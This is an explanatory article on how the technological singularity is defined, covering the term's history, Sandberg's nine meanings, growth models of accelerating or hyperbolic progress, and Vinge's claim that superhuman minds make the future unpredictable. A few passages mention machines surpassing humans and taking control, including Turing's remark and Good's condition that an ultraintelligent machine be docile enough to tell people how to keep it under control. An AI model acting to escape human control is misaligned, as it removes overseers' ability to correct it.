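# The technological singularity: how it is defined, and what would mark the start of an AI takeoff

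## What does "technological singularity" mean, and why are there so many definitions?

The technological singularity is a supposed break in history that would be caused by technology, usually artificial intelligence. Most people who use the term expect the break this century, and most expect machines more capable than humans to cause it. They agree on little else. Some writers mean the moment when machines become smarter than people. Others mean a period of ever faster technical change, the point past which nobody can forecast, or the start of a process in which AI systems design their own successors. These could happen decades apart, and one could happen without the others.

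Much of the disagreement comes from the word "singularity", which is a metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as where it would require dividing by zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Writers have used the word to suggest either a quantity that grows without limit or a region that nobody outside can see into, and they have linked these ideas to different causes.

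### The history of the word

Most histories of the term begin with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The phrase comes from Ulam's summary of the conversation, so a reader cannot tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity", though later writers tend to print the passage as a quotation from von Neumann or even as his forecast. The passage is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

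The focus on machines came from another line of thought. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. The British statistician Irving John Good described a runaway in machine design in 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its standard form and its name, the "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected the explosion to follow. He called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under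 control", a condition that many reprints leave out. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, points out that Good never used the word "singularity".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He recalled in 2001 that he had first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints that recollection and lists his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as its earliest printed example. In that piece, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of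 a black hole". He thought this already affected science-fiction writers, who could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war held back progress in between.

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored, he put dates on it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- a computer that "wakes up";
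- a large network that does so together with its users;
- an interface so close that its users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

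By then the term's meaning was drifting. The dictionary's second quotation, from a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, describes a time when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, but it doesn't involve a superhuman mind. In a reply to commentators in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) remarked that discussions of his work had usually spread to quite different things, and he reduced his own point to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any past advance.

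Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and changed its meaning again. He predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity will come around 2045, two dates that people often confuse. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps to that schedule and describes the event as a merger of humans and machines. Nanotechnology would connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. According to his publisher's summary, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, years before his Singularity. Vinge used the term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so a superintelligent machine built in 2035 would mark the singularity by his definition but not by Kurzweil's.

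### The basic concepts

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ over which tasks and which people. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. The usual wording, which Danaylov reprints, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, including social skills and creative work in science. His definition also covers things other than AI, such as a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and leaves open whether the intellect is conscious.

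*Recursive self-improvement* means that each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. This can happen at a steady pace, for example if every generation takes a year to produce its successor. An *intelligence explosion* also requires each round of progress to come faster than the last, such as in twelve months, then six, then three.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to carry out a task. A system that fixes a program by opening the files, editing them and running the tests is acting as an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to fix it is not.

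*Takeoff* is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or when its effects on the world speed up sharply. Writers on takeoff ask when that period starts and how long it lasts. Many of them avoid the word "singularity", though they often study the same events.

### Nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled the fullest classification of the definitions. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) lists nine meanings he found in the literature, along with some of their proponents.

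| | Meaning | In plain words | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology | Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and produce smarter ones, in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
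| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a mind smarter than humans | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
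| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Sornette, West |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where speeding up turns into slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |

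Some of these imply one another, and others only tend to occur together. Writers often conflate them, and Sandberg notes that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several at once. He blames this confusion for a common bad argument against the whole subject, in which critics assume that every singularity involves a mathematical infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. That objection applies to meaning I and hardly any other. Kurzweil, for example, says that he uses the word as a metaphor and that exponential growth never becomes infinite.

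Other definitions in the table conflict. Under A the singularity is a time of accelerating change, while under H it is the moment when acceleration stops. The choice of definition can also determine whether the singularity is still to come. D. J. LePoire, whose work Sandberg reviews, fitted S-shaped curves to the subfields of physics and found that progress in the field as a whole centred on 1925, so under meaning H physics had its singularity a century ago. Meaning F allows for several past singularities, since in the economist Robin Hanson's account of economic history the world jumped from hunting to farming and then to industry, growing much faster each time.

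### Three groups

Sandberg reduces the nine definitions to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with first noticing these groups, in 1998. In comments on Vinge, Bostrom imagined that superintelligence arrived and progress accelerated sharply, but people could still predict a good deal about the result. He asked whether this would mean that there was no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

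Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed this grouping in more detail in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect as much change as they have seen in their own lives expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions, including AI, with fair precision. The core claim of the *event horizon* school is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least that smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist. The core claim of the *intelligence explosion*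 school is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky thinks the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-run trend of falling computing costs, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon view rules out any such description. The strong explosion view rules out that particular curve, because once machine minds do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend. The claims that the singularity will arrive on a date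 read off a smooth curve, be impossible to foresee, and set off runaway progress therefore cannot all be true at full strength.

Yudkowsky also requires a school to offer more than a definition. He rejects the inflexion point (meaning H) on these grounds, arguing that nothing follows from the fact that technology is developing at its fastest. This seems a little unfair, since H does imply that slower change comes next, but his objection explains why H has dropped out of most later discussion.

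Writers disagree about which school Vinge belongs to. Yudkowsky places him in the event horizon school and calls its definition the original meaning, while Danaylov places him equally in the intelligence explosion school. Vinge's own statements suggest that superhuman intelligence causes the singularity and that the resulting unpredictability gave it its name. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2001 recollection, he gave the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental reason for the event.

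### A common core?

Eden (2016) argues that the idea of a singularity is coherent, although some critics have concluded from its many usages that it is not. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from the London think tank Sapience Project, Eden says that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that IQ tests no longer measure anything useful. The second is acceleration in some quantity, with examples ranging from computations per second per dollar to economic growth. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in history like a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which light cannot escape.

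One of the models in Sandberg's survey puts this to the test. He calls it *linear takeover* and places it under meanings D and F. Human intelligence stays constant at a level X, and machine intelligence Y grows in a straight line:

Y(t) = a + bt

Here a is the machines' starting level, far below X, and b is the fixed amount they gain each year. Suppose ordinary human ability runs from 95 to 105 on some scale, and machines start at 20 and gain two points a year. They spend 37.5 years below the human range, when most people see little of interest, then cross the whole range in five years and keep going. Sandberg supposes that people notice differences near their own level far more than differences below it, so that the machines' *apparent* intelligence grows exponentially, as e^(a + bt). Observers would report a sudden surge even though the machines gained two points every year.

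So this singularity has superintelligence and a turning point, but the underlying ability doesn't accelerate. Eden's claim would become nearly true by definition if Eden replied that a simple sketch is not a "careful" account. A better reply is that, as Sandberg himself allows, a machine's power to affect the world may also grow exponentially with its intelligence. Its effects would then accelerate even though its ability does not.

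Discontinuity seems harder to drop from the definition. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence, but he sees the coming step as no more important than earlier rises in complexity in cosmic history. Eden treats him as a powerful critic of singularity hypotheses rather than a proponent. Meanings G and H don't require superintelligence, so a financial crisis or a levelling-off of growth could qualify. Eden's three features fit the kind of account that Vinge and Kurzweil made famous well, but they don't cover everything that serious writers have called a singularity.

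### Distinctions that cut across the definitions

Two people can agree on one of the nine meanings and still picture very different events.

Definitions may differ over whether the singularity is a moment or a period. Vinge wrote of an event. Kurzweil called it "a future period" in 2005 and an event in 2024. Eden found accounts in which it lasts anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist publisher, defines it as a change that lasts at most perhaps a decade once it starts.

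Definitions also differ in how widely the change is felt. Sandberg separates a *local* singularity, in which one system or a small group pulls far ahead in capability, from a *global* one, in which the whole economy changes. A local singularity could in principle happen inside an AI company while national statistics showed nothing unusual. Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word even for the disruption of single industries, as when digital photography displaced film. Transpolitica suggests a lower-case "s" for that usage.

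Accounts of the singularity also differ in how fast the change would happen. Sandberg lists four timescales on which it might occur: those of computers, hardware development, human life, and history. Yudkowsky's strong explosion is local and happens on the timescale of computers. Heylighen, one of the proponents of meaning F, expects innovation and coordination to bind the world into a single superorganism. That change would be global and much slower, though Heylighen thinks it is relatively near.

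Eden also distinguishes between scenarios in which machines become superintelligent and those in which people do, through implants or biological enhancement. Many writers treat the first kind as a danger to human existence, and writers mostly describe the second as liberation. Good's machine belongs to the first kind and Kurzweil's merger to the second, while Vinge's four routes include both. People surveyed about whether they welcome "the singularity" could therefore be judging either of two opposite prospects.

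### What a usable definition needs

To find out whether a singularity has happened, an observer has to turn the definition into a criterion, a stated test. A usable criterion has four parts:

- a quantity to measure;
- a threshold, the value at which the test is met;
- a comparison group, such as the best human experts or the growth rates of an earlier century;
- a source of data from which anyone can take the reading.

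Kurzweil's well-known 2005 definition of the singularity leaves much unspecified. He described it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He gives no unit for the pace of change, and patents, computing prices and output per worker can all move at different rates. His only threshold is "so rapid", and a Londoner of 1900 who had lived through the arrival of railways, telegraphy and electric light might have said that it had already been met. The pace could be compared with that of earlier centuries or with the speed at which people adapt, but he names no data for either. Only later observers could confirm that the change was irreversible, which bears on claims made in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has already begun.

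Transpolitica describes a related argument that can be turned into a proper criterion, based on when $1,000 will buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the long-run trend continues, that will happen around 2045. This version has a quantity, a threshold, a comparison group (every living person) and a source of data in the prices and speeds of real machines. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005.

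The threshold is the weak part because it depends on an estimate of how much a brain computes. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of one human brain, while the views of others implied a gap as large as a factor of ten billion. Those figures differ by a factor of ten million. At the rate Kurzweil gives, computing takes about three decades to improve that much, so the choice of brain estimate alone could move the date by about three decades. Transpolitica also objects that a computer's abilities depend on its software as well as its hardware, and that breakthroughs in software follow no simple curve. An observer could measure this criterion exactly, see it pass the threshold, and still not know whether human life had changed in the way Kurzweil meant.

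## Is it the point where growth becomes infinite?

Taken literally, a singularity is a date on which some quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg found almost nobody who expects this of a real quantity, but the definition has the advantage of not requiring a threshold. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. People can disagree about which test score counts as human-level, but a quantity approaching infinity would pass any score they chose.

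### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation covers most of the growth models in this debate:

x' = g·x^φ

Here x is whatever grows, such as knowledge, economic output or the ability of AI systems, and x' is the amount it gains per year. The constant g scales that gain, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the current level of x affects further growth. Dividing x' by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). As x rises, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays fixed if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

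Suppose that x starts at 1 and g is 0.03, so that growth begins at 3% a year in every case.

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.6 years | 39.1 years | 55.2 years | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | Doubles every 23 years for ever |
| 2 | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | Infinite at year 33.3 |

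Growth with φ = 1 is exponential, so x has a finite value on every date, however fast it grows. Growth with φ = 2 is hyperbolic. Its solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.03t), which grows without limit as t approaches 33.3 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into that time.

For any φ above 1, x becomes infinite 1/(g(φ − 1)) years after the start. If g is 0.03, that takes 67 years for φ = 1.5 and 333 years for φ = 1.1. Some growth laws are faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, and the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through several of them. If x' = (1 + log x)·x, then x follows a double exponential, so its growth rate grows exponentially but x stays finite at every date. If x' = (1 + log² x)·x, then x becomes infinite at a finite date.

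### Why an exponential has no special point

Popular charts of exponential growth show a line that runs flat for a long time, bends, and then shoots upward. The position of the bend depends on how the chart is drawn, so it can't mark a singularity. In the example with φ = 1, x reaches about 1,000 in year 231, and a chart that ends there shows the bend in its last few decades. A chart that runs to year 462, when x is about a million, also runs flat and then bends upward, but year 231 now lies on the flat part. The curve looks flat before any given date and steep after it. Moving along an exponential has the same effect as changing the units, such as from dollars to cents, so no date on it differs in kind from any other.

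We therefore cannot use an exponential to date a singularity unless we add a separate threshold, as Kurzweil's followers do with the computing power of all human brains. Kendiukhov points out that even from a well-established exponential trend in AI, we can infer almost nothing about when machines will overtake people, or whether they will do so within any reasonable time, because the gap between them could be any size.

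Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth. He also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is a serious problem for claims of exponential growth because nobody has shown that intelligence has a natural unit. It is less of a problem for claims of hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(1 − t), because the logarithm of that function also goes to infinity at t = 1.

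But a hyperbola becomes infinite at its end and has no special point at its start. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) argues that fast growth on such a curve has no mathematically determinable beginning, and that the twentieth century's "population explosion" was the later part of a curve that had been rising all along. So even if growth were heading for infinity, the curve would not give a date when the runaway began.

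### Solomonoff's AI research community

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine inference, applied hyperbolic growth to AI research. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from a time when machines can do a computer scientist's job. C is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both C and x begin at 1.

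C' = R·x

(ln x)' = A·C

In words, money buys new researchers at the current price of computing, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the price halves every two years.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the equation for C gives

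C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

When C is large, the squared term dominates, so the model behaves like growth with φ = 2, and C becomes infinite for any positive R. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has. The exact solution reaches infinity after about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred adds only 17 years. Solomonoff's published figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which Sandberg's survey repeats, are slightly too high.

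Growth becomes infinite only because the artificial researchers make the price fall faster. If they did other work and left the price to human engineers, it would keep halving every four years, and the community would grow exponentially.

Solomonoff also guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then have cost 100 billion dollars, falling to 100 million forty years later if computing costs kept falling. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. He did not expect anything infinite to happen, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, since until then it had depended on a series of radically new technologies.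 The equations also assume that twice as many researchers make prices fall twice as fast, however hard the remaining problems become. Whether AI research feeds back on itself this strongly is an empirical question that the model does not test.

### Looking for the curve in history

If long-run growth were hyperbolic, historical data might reveal the date towards which it is heading. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made the best-known attempt. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they argued, individuals compete for food and space, so crowding slows growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They fitted the curve

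N = K/(T − t)^k

and found k = 0.99, which corresponds to φ of about 2. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average. T, the date of infinite population, came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

That decimal falls in mid-November 2026, and they announced doomsday for Friday the 13th. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and mentions that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit was more serious. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence available in his time.

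The population stopped following the curve within about ten years of publication. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993 and presented population figures going back a million years. In the model, as Sandberg describes it, people live at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people, and more people have more ideas. The population therefore grows in proportion to its own square, so φ is again 2. Kremer found that the growth rate had risen in proportion to population over most of history. His mechanism also suggests why the pattern ended. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer. Once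 higher incomes stopped leading parents to have more children, better technology no longer led to more people.

Other researchers therefore looked at economic output. In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted power laws to world population, world GDP and financial data, adding oscillations that speed up as T approaches. They concluded that the present era must end irreversibly and that ordinary innovation cannot prevent this, because innovation drives the growth.

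*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful work on output. Its series for gross world product runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Earlier fits had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated plagues and wars as errors. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process, so that a bad century also slows the centuries after it, and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. He had hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the fitted model gives almost no chance that output never becomes infinite. The median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), contrasts this with a more conventional forecast in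 which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

Roodman estimates φ for output at about 1.55, well below the population figure of 2, but the two may be compatible. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world output rose roughly as the square of population between the years 1 and 1973. If population follows 1/(T − t), output proportional to its square grows with φ = 1.5.

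Roodman's model also underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it in recent decades. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of what earlier data implied, while the four readings since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

That pattern suits Hanson's account of the same history, which fits two million years of world output with three exponential modes. These correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fitted worse. The growth rate is roughly constant within each mode and rises in the jumps between them. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next jump should come this century. Output would then double far faster than it does now, but growth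 would remain finite.

### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. In its strict form it says that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means φ = 2 for output. He rejected it on several grounds:

- The data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution.
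- Radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought distinct jumps in growth, region by region.
- Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew.
- Human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population before farming.

In the discussion under his post, Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but he thought it more likely that growth within each era was messy, with a rough limit on its speed.

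Roodman replied there that refuting exact proportionality (φ = 2) does not refute his own estimate of 1.55, and that any φ above 1 leads to an infinity. He also complained that writers judge fits by eye. Unless they say how the errors should behave, any curve can be said to fit, because the error term absorbs whatever is left over. On the main point, he conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but he doubted that this rules out a singularity. In Hanson's own extrapolation, the economy doubles in days or weeks in the next growth mode, and another jump after that could bring the doubling time down to seconds.

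Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his data are weak. The first two points in his series are 5,000 years apart. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a standard income and add little independent evidence. He quotes from one widely used set of population figures, whose compilers say that they haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky and then add, "Well, not often." A φ of 1.55 estimated from such figures is weak support for any date, let alone one with a margin of 16 years. As Roodman acknowledges, that margin also leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong form.

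### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil instead forecasts exponential growth whose rate also increases. In his law of accelerating returns, set out in 2001, he argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. The rate of exponential growth rises because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective. When a single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, a new one takes over and the trend continues.

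In Kurzweil's equations, the rate of progress is proportional to existing knowledge, which alone gives exponential growth. He then multiplies by computing resources that grow exponentially on a fixed schedule, which makes the growth double exponential. Sandberg asks why the schedule should be fixed. If more knowledge also led to more computing resources, the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil discussed this with Moravec and Vinge and said that he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1. He suggested that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. He also tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he thought infinite information was unlikely.

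Part of the evidence for the law is a list of milestones, from the early universe to modern technology, that seem to arrive closer and closer together. Theodore Modis compiled such a list from many sources in 2002. He estimated how much complexity each milestone added by assuming that larger steps are followed by shorter gaps, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis objected in 2006 that the data were not independent, and disputed both Kurzweil's method and the assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

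Two people drew opposite conclusions from the same data set, which suggests that the data are weak evidence for either. We know more about recent events, and they seem more important to us, so any list of milestones will probably cluster near the present even if nothing has accelerated. The samples are also tiny. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to derive a series of "mindsteps" that converges on 2053. Korotayev finds that very simple functions describe the milestones surprisingly well, but he still interprets the singularity point as an inflection after which change slows down.

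### What an infinity in a model means

The complaint that infinities are unphysical does apply to these models. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his growth theory, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen turned this into a rule that knowledge can neither become infinite nor start from zero at a finite date. Only φ = 1 satisfies both conditions.

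The usual reply is that an infinity marks the point where a model stops applying. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use those theories everywhere else. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Roodman shows that a small change to the model removes the infinity. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It reinvests in all four, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. A third would take it to 1,764. Output becomes enormous but stays finite because innovations take time to spread, whereas the calculus version assumes that they spread instantly. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output rose sharply and then collapsed.

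This seems a good defence of the models, but it changes the definition. T becomes the latest date by which the old pattern has to end, not the date of the singularity, and the equation doesn't predict what will replace that pattern. Population is the only case that anyone can check so far. The 1960 formula implied that the pattern would break by about 2026, and it broke some sixty years before that, when population growth slowed.

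### What it would take to measure φ

Researchers can test a claim that growth is heading for infinity by measuring φ. This is easy in principle, because the growth rate is g·x^(φ−1), so plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of x gives a line with slope φ − 1.

The measurement needs a quantity with a meaningful scale. A test score capped at 100% will level off even if the ability it measures keeps growing. The quantity must also double many times. If growth starts at 3%, one doubling of x raises it to 6% when φ is 2, to 4.2% when φ is 1.5, and only to 3.2% when φ is 1.1. World output doubled over the 19 years to 2019, and ordinary booms and recessions would hide a change of 0.2 percentage points over such a period. The measurement could take much less time with quantities in AI that double within months.

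Researchers would also have to separate feedback from extra inputs, because growth can speed up when people put in more money and staff each year, whether or not x is feeding its own growth. φ also has to stay the same for long enough to measure. In Kendiukhov's model, people design AI until it matches them and AI does the work afterwards, so researchers cannot use data from before the handover to estimate the exponent that applies after it. The handover might instead be gradual, and the trend would then start to bend upward on a logarithmic chart before AI reached human level.

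An upward bend could also come from a jump to a faster exponential or from a double exponential. The sequence of doubling times distinguishes these curves from a hyperbola. After a jump, the doubling times settle at a new, shorter value. On a double exponential they shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. On a hyperbola with φ = 2 they shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and their sum is 2, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time. All three can begin with one doubling time half as long as the last, so an observer would need to see several more doublings, and account for inputs, to know which curve it was.

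## Is it the point beyond which nobody can predict?

A growth model that reaches infinity at some date gives no forecast beyond that date. Vinge defines the singularity by this failure of prediction, but his definition doesn't depend on a growth curve. Vinge (2005) told a conference that nothing has to become infinite at the singularity.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge ran into this problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and he wanted to follow it with one about the first human to gain superhuman intelligence. He recalled that the editor John Campbell rejected such an attempt, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

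The argument of his 1993 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a few decades, technology will produce minds more capable than any human.
2. Those minds will drive further progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads, and the new minds will be faster still.
3. Existing forecasts assume that human minds make the discoveries and decisions.
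4. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being about as capable as that mind.
5. Existing forecasts therefore fail once such minds exist, and nobody can replace them.

Vinge (1993) doesn't spell out the fourth step. He relies on analogies with animals, and asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplies the fourth step with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making the same moves.

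Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This rules out predicting every decision in every situation, but people could still predict some of them. For example, a superintelligence whose goal is to answer 7 × 8 correctly will say 56. Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance, and claims only that they can't predict specific actions precisely and consistently.

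### Impossible, harder, or impossible for humans

People draw three different conclusions from the argument:

- **Prediction becomes impossible.** Nobody, human or machine, can say anything useful about the world after the singularity.
- **Prediction becomes harder.** Forecasts still beat guessing, but by less than before.
- **Prediction becomes impossible for humans only.** More capable minds can still forecast, and unaided people cannot.

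Vinge's wording moved from the first conclusion towards the second. In the 1995 interview he used the phrase "completely unknowable", which implies that prediction is impossible. Three years later he defended what he called the mild form, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past. He said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. By 2005 his slides described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". His comparison of humans with goldfish best fits the third conclusion, since people can predict a fair amount about people even if goldfish can't.

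Bostrom pointed out that if prediction were impossible, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good singularity, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after it.

### Objections and replies

Most of the objections date from 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and 13 did. Vinge noticed that general audiences usually doubted that machines could match humans at all, whereas these commentators mostly criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

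**People can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it.** Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes an imagined game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for either of them, yet would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn but can be confident of arriving.

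Uncertainty about a stronger player's moves differs from uncertainty about random moves. Suppose a machine picks its moves at random, with the same probabilities that a weak player assigns to Kasparov's moves. The weak player is equally unsure what either opponent will do next, but expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the machine. An opponent's greater ability can make its moves harder to predict while making the result easier to predict.

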